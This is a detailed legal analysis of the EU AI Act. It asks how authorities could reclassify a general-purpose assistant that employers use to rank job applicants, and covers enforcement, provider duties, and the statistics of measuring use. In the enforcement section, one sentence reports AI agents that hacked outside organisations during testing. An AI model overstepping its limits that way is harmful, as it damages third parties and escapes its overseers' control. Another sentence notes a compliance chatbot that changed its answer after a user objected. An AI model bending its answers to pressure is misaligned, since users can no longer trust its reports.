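The fines depend on whether the provider made a mistake or evaded the rules. After an honest mistake, Article 80 provides for a fine only if the provider misses the deadline to comply. But if the authority shows that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements, the provider faces a fine even if it complies at once. To impose that fine, the authority must prove a motive, as in the EU's abuse-of-rights cases. An email proposing to call a ranking tool a "sorter" to save the cost of a conformity assessment would be strong evidence.

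Article 99 of the European Union's AI Act sets no separate maximum fine for circumvention. The maximum is most likely the one for breaches of a provider's duties, which is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, and in 2026 the EU extended this rule to somewhat larger firms.

*Article 80* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2026 as the date of application. But the rules that make Annex III systems high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, so until then authorities have a procedure for moving these systems into a high-risk class that does not yet legally exist for them.

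### Providers that deny any Annex III purpose

Article 80 covers only systems that a provider has classified as non-high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(3)". The provider in the running example has not used that exemption, because it denies that its assistant has any Annex III purpose.

The heading of Article 80 refers more broadly to systems classified as non-high-risk "in application of Annex III", but it gives an authority only a weak argument, because a heading cannot extend the paragraph beneath it. The evaluation would not fit either, because the conditions in Article 6(3) concern how limited a system's task is and do not help an authority decide whether recruitment is one of its purposes.

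As a result, a provider that admits that its system has an Annex III purpose, documents its reasoning and registers the system is easier to pursue under Article 80 than one that denies the purpose. This gives providers a reason to deny the purpose whenever their materials make the denial plausible.

Authorities can still act against a provider that denies its system is high-risk. The EU's market surveillance regulation, Regulation 2019/1020, gives them general powers to demand documents, obtain a product under a cover identity and test it, and order a company to end an infringement. If the assistant is high-risk because of a deemed purpose, its provider breaks the law by selling it without a conformity assessment. An authority can act on that breach directly and would decide the assistant's class as part of proving it.

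An authority using its powers to overturn a provider's classification would have to apply Article 6 as it stands. It could use them to reject a purpose statement that the provider's own marketing contradicts, but not to reject a consistently stated exclusion merely because 4,000 employers ignore it.

### Systems that present a risk

Article 79 looks more promising because it applies to AI systems of any class that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It takes its definition of risk from Regulation 2019/1020, under which a product presents a risk if its potential harm goes beyond what is reasonable for its intended purpose or under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. Observed use is clearly relevant to that test. If the assistant consistently ranked women below equally qualified men, an authority would have a good reason to open the procedure, whatever the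 provider's terms said.

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, the authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, and it can order correction, withdrawal or recall only if it finds a breach. An assistant outside the high-risk class has few duties to breach, and the main one is to let people know that they are dealing with AI. If the provider meets that duty, the evaluation ends without an order, however unfair the assistant's rankings are.

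Article 82 lets an authority act against a system that complies with the law but still presents a risk. However, it covers only high-risk systems, so the authority would have to reclassify the assistant before using this power. A recital also describes the Article 79 procedure as one for high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that breach the transparency rules (European Union, 2024). The recital cannot narrow the article, but it suggests that legislators did not design Article 79 to change a system's class.

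The deadlines support the same conclusion. A provider that receives an order under Article 79 has at most 15 working days to comply, whereas Article 80 sets no maximum. A provider may be able to withdraw a dangerous product or add a missing notice within 15 working days, but it would rarely have time to build a risk management system, test a general assistant for use in recruitment and complete a conformity assessment.

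Article 79 could still help applicants indirectly. An authority that identifies a risk to fundamental rights must inform and cooperate with the bodies that protect those rights, such as a national equality body. The equality body may be able to act against the employers under discrimination law, which applies regardless of the assistant's risk class.

### Systems that deployers can use for a high-risk purpose

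The wording of Article 75(2) comes closest to letting authorities override a provider's classification. The European Commission's *Article 75* gives the current text, which covers any general-purpose AI system that deployers can use directly for "at least one purpose" classified as high-risk. If national authorities have sufficient reason to consider such a system non-compliant, they must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it.

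The assistant fits this description, since employers can use it to rank applicants without changing it. An authority might then argue as follows:

1. Article 75(2) assumes that these systems have requirements to meet.
2. It identifies them by what deployers can do with them.
3. Therefore a system must meet the high-risk requirements if deployers can use it for a high-risk purpose.

Article 75(2) determines when authorities must cooperate, and it does not imply that every system it covers is high-risk. Such a system may breach the transparency rules, or it may be high-risk because its provider markets it for recruitment. If a possible high-risk use were enough to make a system high-risk, the classification rules in Article 6 would have little effect.

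The recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu supports the narrower reading because it presents these rules as a way to clarify responsibilities and avoid overlapping powers. Cooperation is also useful in practice because the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation.

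In 2026 the EU left Article 75(2) unchanged but gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for many general-purpose systems. Article 75(2) now matters mainly when one company builds an assistant on another company's model and a national authority supervises the assistant. If the assistant is high-risk and the authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information. The AI Office must then send the authority whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

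### The AI Office or a national authority

The AI Office alone is responsible for a system if the same provider developed both the system and its underlying model. The amending regulation extended this rule to providers in the same corporate group, so a company cannot change its supervisor by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. The AI Office is also responsible for any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, and ChatGPT now falls under both rules.

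Where responsibility depends on a shared developer, national authorities keep four groups of systems:

- those related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I;
- those for critical infrastructure;
- those provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, within the limits of Article 74(6);
- those for the administration of justice.

Recruitment is not on this list, so the AI Office would decide the class of the assistant in the running example, because one company makes both the assistant and its model. If an unrelated company had built a competing CV-sorting tool on that model, a national authority would decide that tool's class. Two authorities could therefore judge very similar rankings of the same applicants.

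The exceptions are hard to apply to a deemed purpose. If a provider sells its assistant for "every task", the assistant's deemed purpose may include helping judges and running a power grid as well as recruitment. National authorities are responsible for systems with the first two purposes, while the AI Office would handle recruitment. The Act does not specify whether one excepted purpose takes the whole assistant out of the AI Office's hands or only part of the case. This problem does not arise if the assistant is part of a very large platform or search engine, because the exceptions do not apply when the AI Office is responsible on that ground.

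The AI Office is also not responsible for deployers outside the provider's group, so the 4,000 employers stay under national supervision. The AI Office would decide the assistant's class, but much of the evidence about how the employers rank applicants would be in their offices. To get that evidence, the AI Office can ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf.

A national authority that suspects the provider of an infringement can also send the AI Office a reasoned request, with the relevant facts and the provisions at issue. The AI Office doesn't have to act, but it must "take utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either announce that it intends to act or explain why it will not.

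### From a complaint to the Court of Justice

Suppose the provider launches its assistant in 2028. The terms exclude recruitment, but on its sales page the provider praises a personnel manager who used the assistant to produce a shortlist. A rejected applicant complains to the AI Office.

The AI Office can gather information before it opens an investigation. It can send the provider a simple request. The provider may decline to answer, but risks a fine if its answer is incorrect or misleading. The AI Office can instead demand the information by formal decision, which the provider can challenge in court. It can also order the provider to give access to the assistant, explain how it works and keep relevant data. In a case about observed use, the order to keep data may be the most valuable, because the provider might otherwise delete its records on schedule.

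AI Office officials can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks only that the coercive measures are not arbitrary or excessive, and cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

The AI Office can open a formal investigation once it has reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance. The conflict between the terms and the sales page would very probably be enough. The provider may then offer commitments, for example to delete the story and make the assistant decline to rank applicants. If the AI Office accepts them, it can make them binding and end the case. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the facts change materially.

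Commitments could protect applicants more than a change to the sales page alone, since the provider would have to address the ranking itself. But the AI Office can accept them only to ensure compliance with the Act, and a provider whose exclusion is consistent may see no reason to offer any.

If no commitments settle the matter, the AI Office sends the provider its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The provider can defend itself and can see the file on negotiated terms, but it has no right to see the AI Office's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities. If the AI Office then finds an infringement, it adopts a decision ordering the provider to comply within a reasonable period and publishes the decision's main content. If it finds no grounds for such a decision, it must close the case, which is the likely result under present law for a provider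 with a consistent exclusion.

The AI Office can impose fines for a wider range of infringements than Article 99 lists. Under the new Article 75c, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover apply to breaches of any applicable provision for which the Act sets no other ceiling. If the provider's annual turnover were €3.65 billion, the maximum fine would be €109.5 million.

To enforce a decision, the AI Office can add a periodic penalty of up to 5% of the provider's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a provider with an average daily turnover of €10 million, this would be up to €500,000 a day. If the provider does not comply, the AI Office can also recover the cost of its supervision and enforcement.

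The provider can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The AI Office generally has five years to impose a penalty, but for a continuing infringement, such as continuing to sell a misclassified assistant, the period starts only when the infringement ends.

### What the files and the register contain

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the 2026 amendments, would have abolished the duty to register systems exempted under Article 6(3). Legislators kept the duty because they considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

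They did remove the short summary of why the provider considers its system not to be high-risk and the list of member states where it has sold the system from the registration form. The form still includes the system's intended purpose and the Article 6(3) condition the provider relies on. A journalist or trade union can therefore see that a company considers its CV tool a narrow procedural one, but not why. An authority can still get the reasoning by asking for the full assessment.

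The assistant in the running example has no such assessment or entry. The duty to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, would not help either, because it applies only to providers of high-risk systems. The AI Office would depend on complaints, requests from national authorities and its own demands for information.

If the assistant were part of a very large search engine, the provider's risk assessments under the Digital Services Act might describe how people use it. According to recital 32 of the amending regulation, the AI Office should start from those assessments. But under the same recital, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

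### Systems already on the market

Even a successful reclassification may impose no new duties. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system sold before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The exemption covers operators, which include both providers and deployers. If it applies to the assistant, the 4,000 employers are also exempt from the duties of deployers of high-risk systems.

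Under Recital 39, the relevant date is when the first unit of a "type and model" lawfully went on the market. If the provider launches its assistant in March 2027 and never changes the design significantly, a customer who signs up in 2030 still gets an exempt system. The reference to units fits physical products such as lifts better than online services, but the result seems clear enough.

Customers cannot end the exemption by changing how they use the assistant. If the number of employers using it to rank applicants grew from 4,000 to 40,000 by 2029, the design and the provider's duties would stay the same.

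The rules are less clear when the provider changes the system's purpose instead. Recital 177 of the original Act refers to significant changes in "design or intended purpose", but Article 111(2) mentions only design, both in the original and in the 2026 rewrite. A provider that begins advertising an unchanged assistant for recruitment in 2029 could therefore claim the exemption. An authority could reply that the exemption protects systems that were already high-risk before the deadline, whereas this one became high-risk only through the advertising. The authority's reading is better because the aim was to give providers of existing high-risk systems time to adapt, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

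The amending regulation does not define a significant change in design. Replacing a chatbot's underlying model would very likely qualify, while a new menu would not.

### Enforcement so far

No authority has overturned a classification under Annex III, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. Early enforcement has concerned other parts of the Act. In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections, which dealt with prohibited practices.

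The AI Office has started with general-purpose models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Those cases concern safety during testing rather than the purpose of a product.

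The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office's requests included questions about security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The last subject is closer to the problem of observed use. The answers could show how much large providers know about their customers' activities, even though the AI Office asked for them under the rules on models.

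Staffing may limit how many cases the AI Office can handle. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission estimated that supervising AI systems and running an EU-level testing scheme would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. The amended Act requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but only within the normal budget procedure.

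## When a deployer's new use makes it the provider

The AI Act deals with the 4,000 employers mainly by shifting duties to them, without reclassifying the original assistant. Under Article 25, a company that turns another company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of that system and takes on a provider's duties. An authority does not have to reject the original provider's stated purpose, because the new system is judged by the new provider's purpose.

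### When the duties pass

Article 25(1) has three triggers. Under points (a) and (b), a company becomes the provider of a system that is already high-risk by putting its own name on it or by substantially modifying it. Only point (c) can apply to the assistant in the running example, as long as the provider's exclusion of recruitment holds. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, requires all of the following:

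- The person acting is a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party. The last term is open-ended and could include a consultant who sets up the assistant for a client.
- That person modifies the system's intended purpose.
- The system, which may be a general-purpose AI system, "has not been classified as high-risk".
- The system is already on the market or in service.
- The modification makes the system high-risk under Article 6. Setting up the assistant only to schedule interviews would not do so.

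An employer could meet point (c) without changing the software, because the point mentions only the system's purpose. The European Union defines a substantial modification as a change to the system itself, with a modified purpose as one possible result. Companies can agree by contract to allocate the duties differently under point (a), but point (c) contains no such option.

### What the original provider still owes

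Once the duties pass to the deployer, the original provider is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system". If one employer turns the assistant into a screening tool, the original provider stops being responsible for that tool but remains the provider of the assistant that its other 199,999 customers use.

The original provider must also help the deployer that replaces it as provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) specifies that this help includes technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation.

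However, a provider has none of these duties if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The original Act had a similar exception, but it mentioned only the duty to hand over documentation. The new wording also mentions the duty to cooperate.

Under Article 25(2), a provider can remove a duty just by stating in writing that a use is forbidden. It does not have to block that use, look for customers who ignore the ban or close their accounts. By contrast, when an authority works out a system's intended purpose, an exclusion in the terms is only one piece of evidence, and the provider's own marketing can outweigh it.

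The best wording also differs between the Commission's draft guidelines and Article 25(2) of the AI Act. "Not for high-risk uses under the AI Act" is probably too abstract to limit the intended purpose under the guidelines, but it is almost exactly the wording Article 25(2) calls for. A ban on ranking job applicants is concrete enough for the guidelines, but it may not make clear that a school must not turn the assistant into a tool for marking exams, so a careful provider will include both statements.

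The exception is badly drafted because it begins "This paragraph shall not apply", which also disapplies the paragraph's rule that the original provider stops being the provider. Read literally, a provider that forbade high-risk use would remain a provider of the employer's screening tool, while one that forbade nothing would be released. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended that. The rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation, so a court would very probably limit the exception to those duties.

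An employer that gets no help under Article 25(2) might try Article 25(4). This requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model or component used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It has no exception for suppliers that have forbidden high-risk use, but a supplier could answer that it never agreed to supply a high-risk system, and could close the employer's account for breaching its terms. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles the Act assigns. Those roles are a particularly poor fit for an employer whose supplier has forbidden its use of the system.

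### Three people who compare CVs

Suppose a job-seeker pastes three drafts of her own CV into the assistant and asks which best fits a job advertisement. She is not a deployer if this is a personal, non-professional activity. A freelance designer pitching for a contract might not meet that condition as easily, and Article 25 also covers any "other third party", a term not expressly limited to professional users. But neither use makes the assistant high-risk. The European Commission leaves candidates' CV tools outside Annex III because the candidate starts and manages the use, beyond the employer's control. It treats tools that rank vacancies for a candidate the same way.

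An employer with a dozen recruiters might go further. It writes a standing instruction to score every CV from 0 to 100, connects the assistant to its applicant database, names the result "Shortlister" and tells the recruiters to interview nobody who scores below 70. It has now specified a use, a context and conditions, much as a provider does in its own materials, and has very probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It might be one even without Article 25, since the Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, including for its own use. Lawyers could dispute whether configuring a chatbot counts as developing a system, but they don't need to settle that under point (c). A national authority, rather than the AI Office, would probably supervise Shortlister, because the tool and its underlying model now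 have different providers.

The remaining user is a manager who pastes in forty CVs, asks for the best five and interviews them. The effect on the other thirty-five applicants is much the same as if Shortlister had scored them. But the manager's employer has not configured anything, named anything or instructed anyone, so whether it counts as the provider depends on what it means to "modify" a purpose.

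### Whether use alone modifies a purpose

The employer has a simple argument that it is not a provider:

1. A system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its own materials.
2. A customer cannot change those materials.
3. Therefore a customer cannot modify the intended purpose, however it uses the system.

A narrow reading, on which only some departures from a system's intended purpose modify that purpose, fits the Act's definition of misuse. If every departure modified the purpose, each new use would accord with the new purpose and no longer be misuse. A broad reading would also produce thousands of providers of practically the same system, each with its own conformity assessment.

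But under this argument, point (c) would never apply to deployers, because no deployer, including the employer that built Shortlister, can rewrite the original provider's materials. Point (c) expressly applies to deployers, and courts avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. "Modify" must therefore include replacing the provider's purpose with one's own.

On the best reading, a deployer modifies the purpose when it specifies a new one roughly as a provider would, such as through a saved configuration, written instructions or a staff policy. The manager who pastes in forty CVs is then misusing the assistant without modifying its purpose. If the company instructs every manager in its personnel handbook to rank applicants this way, the handbook works like instructions for use, and the company has probably become a provider.

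Under this reading, an employer can avoid a provider's duties by using the assistant informally, even though a manager who improvises a new prompt for each vacancy may treat applicants less consistently than a configured tool would. If most of the 4,000 employers paste in CVs, neither they nor the original provider has any high-risk duties. An authority that wanted to avoid this result could argue that an employer that ranks applicants month after month has shown what it intends the assistant for. This argument is possible but stretches the text, because point (c) refers to modifying a purpose, not to using a system.

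Data protection law has a similar rule without this difficulty. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor (a company that handles personal data on another's behalf) counts as a controller if it determines the purposes and means of processing. If a payroll firm uses its client's salary records to sell loans to the client's employees, it becomes the controller for that marketing, whatever its contract says. As with Article 25, the firm's new status covers only the activity for which it set the purpose.

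The GDPR defines a controller as whoever determines the purposes and means of processing, so it doesn't raise the question of how a processor could modify a purpose that only someone else can set. Article 28(10) also applies only when a processor has broken the law, whereas a deployer can lawfully become a provider. Under that article, the original controller keeps its own duties. The rule isn't needed in the running example, because the manager's employer is already the controller.

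### If the provider's exclusion fails

Article 25(1)(c) produces a different result if the provider's marketing defeats its exclusion of high-risk uses under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines. If the sales page praises a personnel manager for shortlisting applicants with the assistant, the assistant was high-risk from the day it went on sale. An employer that ranks applicants with it is using it for its deemed purpose, so the employer has neither changed that purpose nor made the assistant high-risk. The original provider has had the provider's duties from the start, and the employer has only a deployer's duties.

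The original provider could reply that point (c) requires only that the system "has not been classified as high-risk", and that nobody had classified it that way. This would not help, because the employer still has not modified the system's purpose.

This may be true of many existing products. DLA Piper (2026) notes that many general-purpose AI providers market their products for a wide range of uses, and that some explicitly mention recruitment, legal research or public sector decisions.

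Unless a contract allocates the duties otherwise, the employer that built Shortlister becomes the provider under point (a) because it put its own name on a system that was already high-risk. It is harder to say whether the employer also made a substantial modification under point (b). That term covers changes that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and a provider that thought its assistant was not high-risk would not have carried out an assessment.

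An employer may therefore have to study its supplier's advertising to learn whether it is legally the provider. In an investigation, the employer will want to show that the supplier promoted ranking, and the supplier will want to show that it consistently forbade it. If the AI Office and the national authority supervising the employer disagreed about the marketing, each could conclude that the company supervised by the other was the provider.

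### Whether a small employer could comply

A firm of 30 people that fills four vacancies a year might write the assistant into its hiring policy. If doing so makes the firm a provider, it must meet all the requirements for a high-risk system.

Some of this is manageable. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, although the amended Act requires them to keep the rigour needed to comply. In 2026 the European Union also allowed all of them to set up a quality management system in a simplified way, which only microenterprises could do before. The firm would not need an outside body to certify its system, since biometrics is currently the only Annex III use that can require one.

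The greater obstacle is a lack of information. The Act requires a high-risk system built on a trained model to have been developed with data that meet its quality criteria, but the firm did not choose the assistant's training data and has probably never seen a description of them. A simpler form does not help if the firm lacks the information to fill it in, and an original provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use does not have to give the firm documentation. The firm might obtain some information under the rules on general-purpose models, which require model providers to keep documentation for companies that build on their models. But a firm that has only adopted a finished chatbot may not qualify, and general documentation about a model would not show how accurately it ranks applicants for the firm's warehouse jobs.

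The firm could follow technical standards and be presumed to comply, but most of them are not yet available. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

A small employer could therefore probably write the required procedures, but it could not show that the system meets all the requirements without the original provider's help. Realistically, it can either stop using the assistant to rank applicants or buy a recruitment tool whose provider has already done this work. If it buys such a tool, the employer has only the duties of a deployer.

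### The missing guidelines

The European Commission has not yet explained what counts as modifying a purpose. Paragraph 14 of its draft on classification largely repeats the three triggers in Article 25(1). The Commission adds in a footnote that it is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, with more detail on when each trigger applies. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists these as planned, along with guidelines on substantial modification and on simplified quality management for smaller companies.

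The Commission does not appear to have published the Article 25 guidelines by early December 2026, a year before the rules for recruitment systems start to apply. It would help most by including examples that fall between the manager with forty CVs and Shortlister, such as a prompt that one recruiter saves and shares with two colleagues.

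## What observed use can and cannot show

The running example assumes that 2% of business customers rank applicants and that they do so in 0.5% of conversations. A real authority would have to prove such numbers before relying on them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats authorities' power to rely on actual use as unsettled. Even if authorities have this power, the companies that run the chatbots hold most of the evidence.

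### Studies of real conversations

The best-known study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenAI and Harvard. It covers consumer accounts from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, the sample was 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. The researchers had a language model label each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and did not read the messages themselves. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Three topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) made up nearly 80% of conversations.

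OpenAI now regularly publishes newer figures. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), last updated in October, runs to September 2026 but still covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. It leaves out enterprise accounts, so an employer that ranks applicants through a company account would not appear in these figures. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business use. The figures also exclude people who have opted out of having their data used for training, according to OpenAI's description of the method (2026).

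The latest edition of the Economic Index, published in June, draws on Claude conversations sampled every day (Anthropic, 2026). It sorts them by purpose (work, personal use or coursework) and into more than 30 kinds of output. About 35% of conversations in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products were personal on weekdays, and just under 50% at weekends. Work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), while analyses and summaries made up 6%. Claude does the labelling itself. The January edition explains that Anthropic asks Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts (Anthropic, 2026).

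The method behind the Index is Clio, a system for finding patterns in conversations without exposing individual users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, describes its main steps:

1. A model extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. Clio groups similar descriptions into clusters and produces a summary of each.
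3. It discards clusters with few conversations or few users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A model grades each remaining summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

Discarding small clusters protects users but can hide rare uses. In a random sample of 5,000 of the assistant's conversations, about 25 would involve ranking applicants. If clusters of fewer than 50 conversations were discarded, the published results would not show this use.

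### Matching the categories to Annex III

The published categories do not correspond to Annex III uses. A shortlist of applicants could count as writing or practical guidance in OpenAI's scheme, and as a document or an analysis in Anthropic's. The closest match is probably O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of job tasks, which both companies use to classify work. One of its broad categories, staffing, covers recruiting, interviewing, selecting, hiring and promoting people, so even an exact figure for staffing would combine drafting interview questions with deciding whom to interview. Broad activities also reveal little about who is using a chatbot, because the same seven work activities dominate in nearly every occupation, according to Deming, who co-wrote the 2025 ChatGPT study.

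Other studies use even broader categories. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), "market work" includes paid work, job searches and the work of teachers and school administrators. An employer ranking applicants, an applicant improving her CV and a teacher marking exams would all count as market work, but Annex III covers only the employer's use and the teacher's. The classifier in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) has "rewrite this HR complaint" as its example of a work message, which either a personnel manager or the employee who was complaining could have sent.

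These studies were designed to answer economic questions, but a company could use the same data to study legal ones. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. An authority could ask a provider for the same arrangement to study the use of its system for ranking applicants.

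Surveys of employers, schools and public bodies could fill some of the gaps, but only if they record which product an organisation uses, for which decision, and how much it relies on the product's output. Few surveys are this specific. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a mapping of police technology in England and Wales that found 61 AI tools across 45 forces. About a third used language models, mainly to summarise, transcribe and find information. The count covers tools rather than decisions and does not show how many were general chatbots.

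### The same prompt from an employer and a student

An employer choosing whom to interview might give the assistant five CVs and a job description and ask it to rank the candidates. This use is listed in Annex III. A student on a personnel management course might make the same request with CVs from a textbook, and nobody's job would depend on the answer. If the wording is identical, no classifier that reads only the text can tell the two uses apart.

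The type of account and the earlier messages may help, but considerable doubt remains. Anthropic says it cannot conclusively identify the jobs of the people making requests. Its figures suggest that a person's job and the task at hand can differ widely. Managers made up 23% of the roughly 9,700 users in a survey it linked to usage data, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. The survey does not represent all users, so the comparison is rough.

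A conversation also ends too early to show whether the assistant appreciably influenced the decision, which is the test in the Commission's draft guidelines. The provider may have a record of the five names the assistant recommended, but the employer has the evidence of whether it interviewed those five, ignored the list or had already made up its mind.

### How consistently people and models assign a risk class

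Even when the facts are clear, people find it hard to classify a system under the AI Act. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of a large industrial company a web tool that led them through the rules. Eleven of them used it on an AI system from their own work while researchers watched. Afterwards, only half of those who answered a questionnaire felt confident applying the rules with the tool alone. The other 67 used it unobserved, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions.

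In the observed sessions, people often struggled to classify systems with a broad range of functions, which suggests that general assistants may be hard to classify. Several also made mistakes about the banned practices because they considered how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended use, unintentionally applying something like a test of foreseeable use. The researchers measured confidence and difficulty, but not how often two people would put the same system in the same class.

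Software is not yet a dependable substitute. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined 12 tools that claim to help companies with the Act. One chatbot-based tool classified a system as prohibited when the tool ran on GPT-4o and, correctly, as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. Newer models may well give steadier answers, but they would not fix another problem the study found. None of the tools visibly checked whether the user's description was complete or consistent, so a provider that describes its assistant as a writing aid will have it classified as one.

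Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) report better results in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*. Their system found 88% of the high-risk cases, and 82% of the cases it labelled high-risk were high-risk. But a language model wrote all 339 scenarios in the benchmark, each to fit a chosen risk class and with a stated intended use. The benchmark therefore does not test the case that matters for an override, in which the stated purpose indicates one class and the observed use another.

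*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) provides some evidence on how well people agree about the Act's text. Four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into three categories, and their agreement was 0.69 on kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is respectable, but the raters were classifying requirements, and AI systems may be harder to classify.

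### When four flags in five are wrong

An authority could ask the provider to build a classifier for conversations that rank job applicants. Its accuracy would depend on what it had to identify. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a four-country study with the same title as the 2025 paper, checked its classifiers against human labels. Agreement was high on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, with a kappa of 0.82 on 194 conversations. The kappa was only 0.55 on what the user was trying to do, and the human labels matched for just 35% of the conversations the classifier labelled "expressing".

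Suppose the provider's classifier does much better. It catches 95% of the conversations that rank applicants (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 98% of the others (its specificity), so it wrongly flags 2% of them. In 100,000 conversations:

- 500 rank applicants, and the classifier flags 475 of them;
- 99,500 do not, and it flags 1,990 of those by mistake;
- it flags 2,465 in all, or about 2.5% of traffic, and only 475 of these flags, about 19%, are right.

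The classifier is accurate on both kinds of conversation, but conversations without the use in question are 199 times as common as those with it. A small error rate on the more common kind therefore produces far more flags than the real cases do. An authority that relied on the raw figure would overstate the use about fivefold.

The error in the total can be corrected. The flagged share is the sensitivity times the true share, plus the rate of wrong flags times everything else. Solving for the true share gives the standard formula:

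true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the formula gives (0.02465 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.00465 / 0.93 = 0.005, which matches the original 0.5%.

This correction works only if the error rates are right, and when a use is rare, the rate of wrong flags has to be known very precisely. If the classifier wrongly flags 2.4% of the other conversations instead of 2%, the same 2,465 flags imply a true share of about 0.07%. If it wrongly flags 1.6%, the true share is about 0.93%. To estimate the rate to within 0.4 percentage points, people would have to label roughly 4,700 conversations that do not rank applicants. With only 194, four wrong flags would be compatible with a rate between about 0.8% and 5.2%, and the corrected share could be anything from zero to about 1.8%.

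### From conversations to employers

The formula corrects the total but does not show which flags are right, which is a problem for counting employers. Suppose the 200,000 business customers produce all the traffic, with 100 conversations each a month, and the 4,000 employers among them each use 25 of theirs to rank applicants. A customer that never ranks anyone would still have an 87% chance of at least one wrong flag in a month. Counting every flagged customer as an employer would therefore wrongly add about 170,000 businesses to the 4,000.

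Counting only customers with at least ten flags a month works much better. If mistakes were random, this would catch practically all of the 4,000 and only about seven others. But real mistakes are not random. A careers service that reviews students' CVs all day could get ten wrong flags every morning. A small firm that fills one vacancy a year might never reach ten, although its applicants are ranked too.

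The authority could also survey customers. If it questioned 1,000 chosen at random and 20 said that they ranked applicants with the assistant, the true number among all customers would probably lie between about 2,600 and 6,100. The authority would not need access to conversations, and it could ask whether employers follow the ranking. However, some employers would deny using the assistant this way because it breaches the provider's terms.

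### What providers cannot see

All of this assumes that the provider has the conversations. If it has released a model's weights publicly, people can run the model on their own computers, and the provider receives no record of what they do. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider does not keep their conversations. Others reach a model through another company's cloud service, and Anthropic's Index covers only programming traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic.

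Missing data can matter more than classifier errors. Suppose the provider keeps 90% of the assistant's conversations and correctly finds that 0.5% of them involve ranking job applicants. The overall share could then be anywhere from 0.45%, if none of the missing conversations involve ranking, to 10.45%, if all of them do. The true share is very likely near the bottom of that range, but employers that handle applicants' personal data have a good reason to ask the provider not to keep their conversations, so ranking may well be more common in the missing conversations than in the rest.

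### The privacy cost of looking

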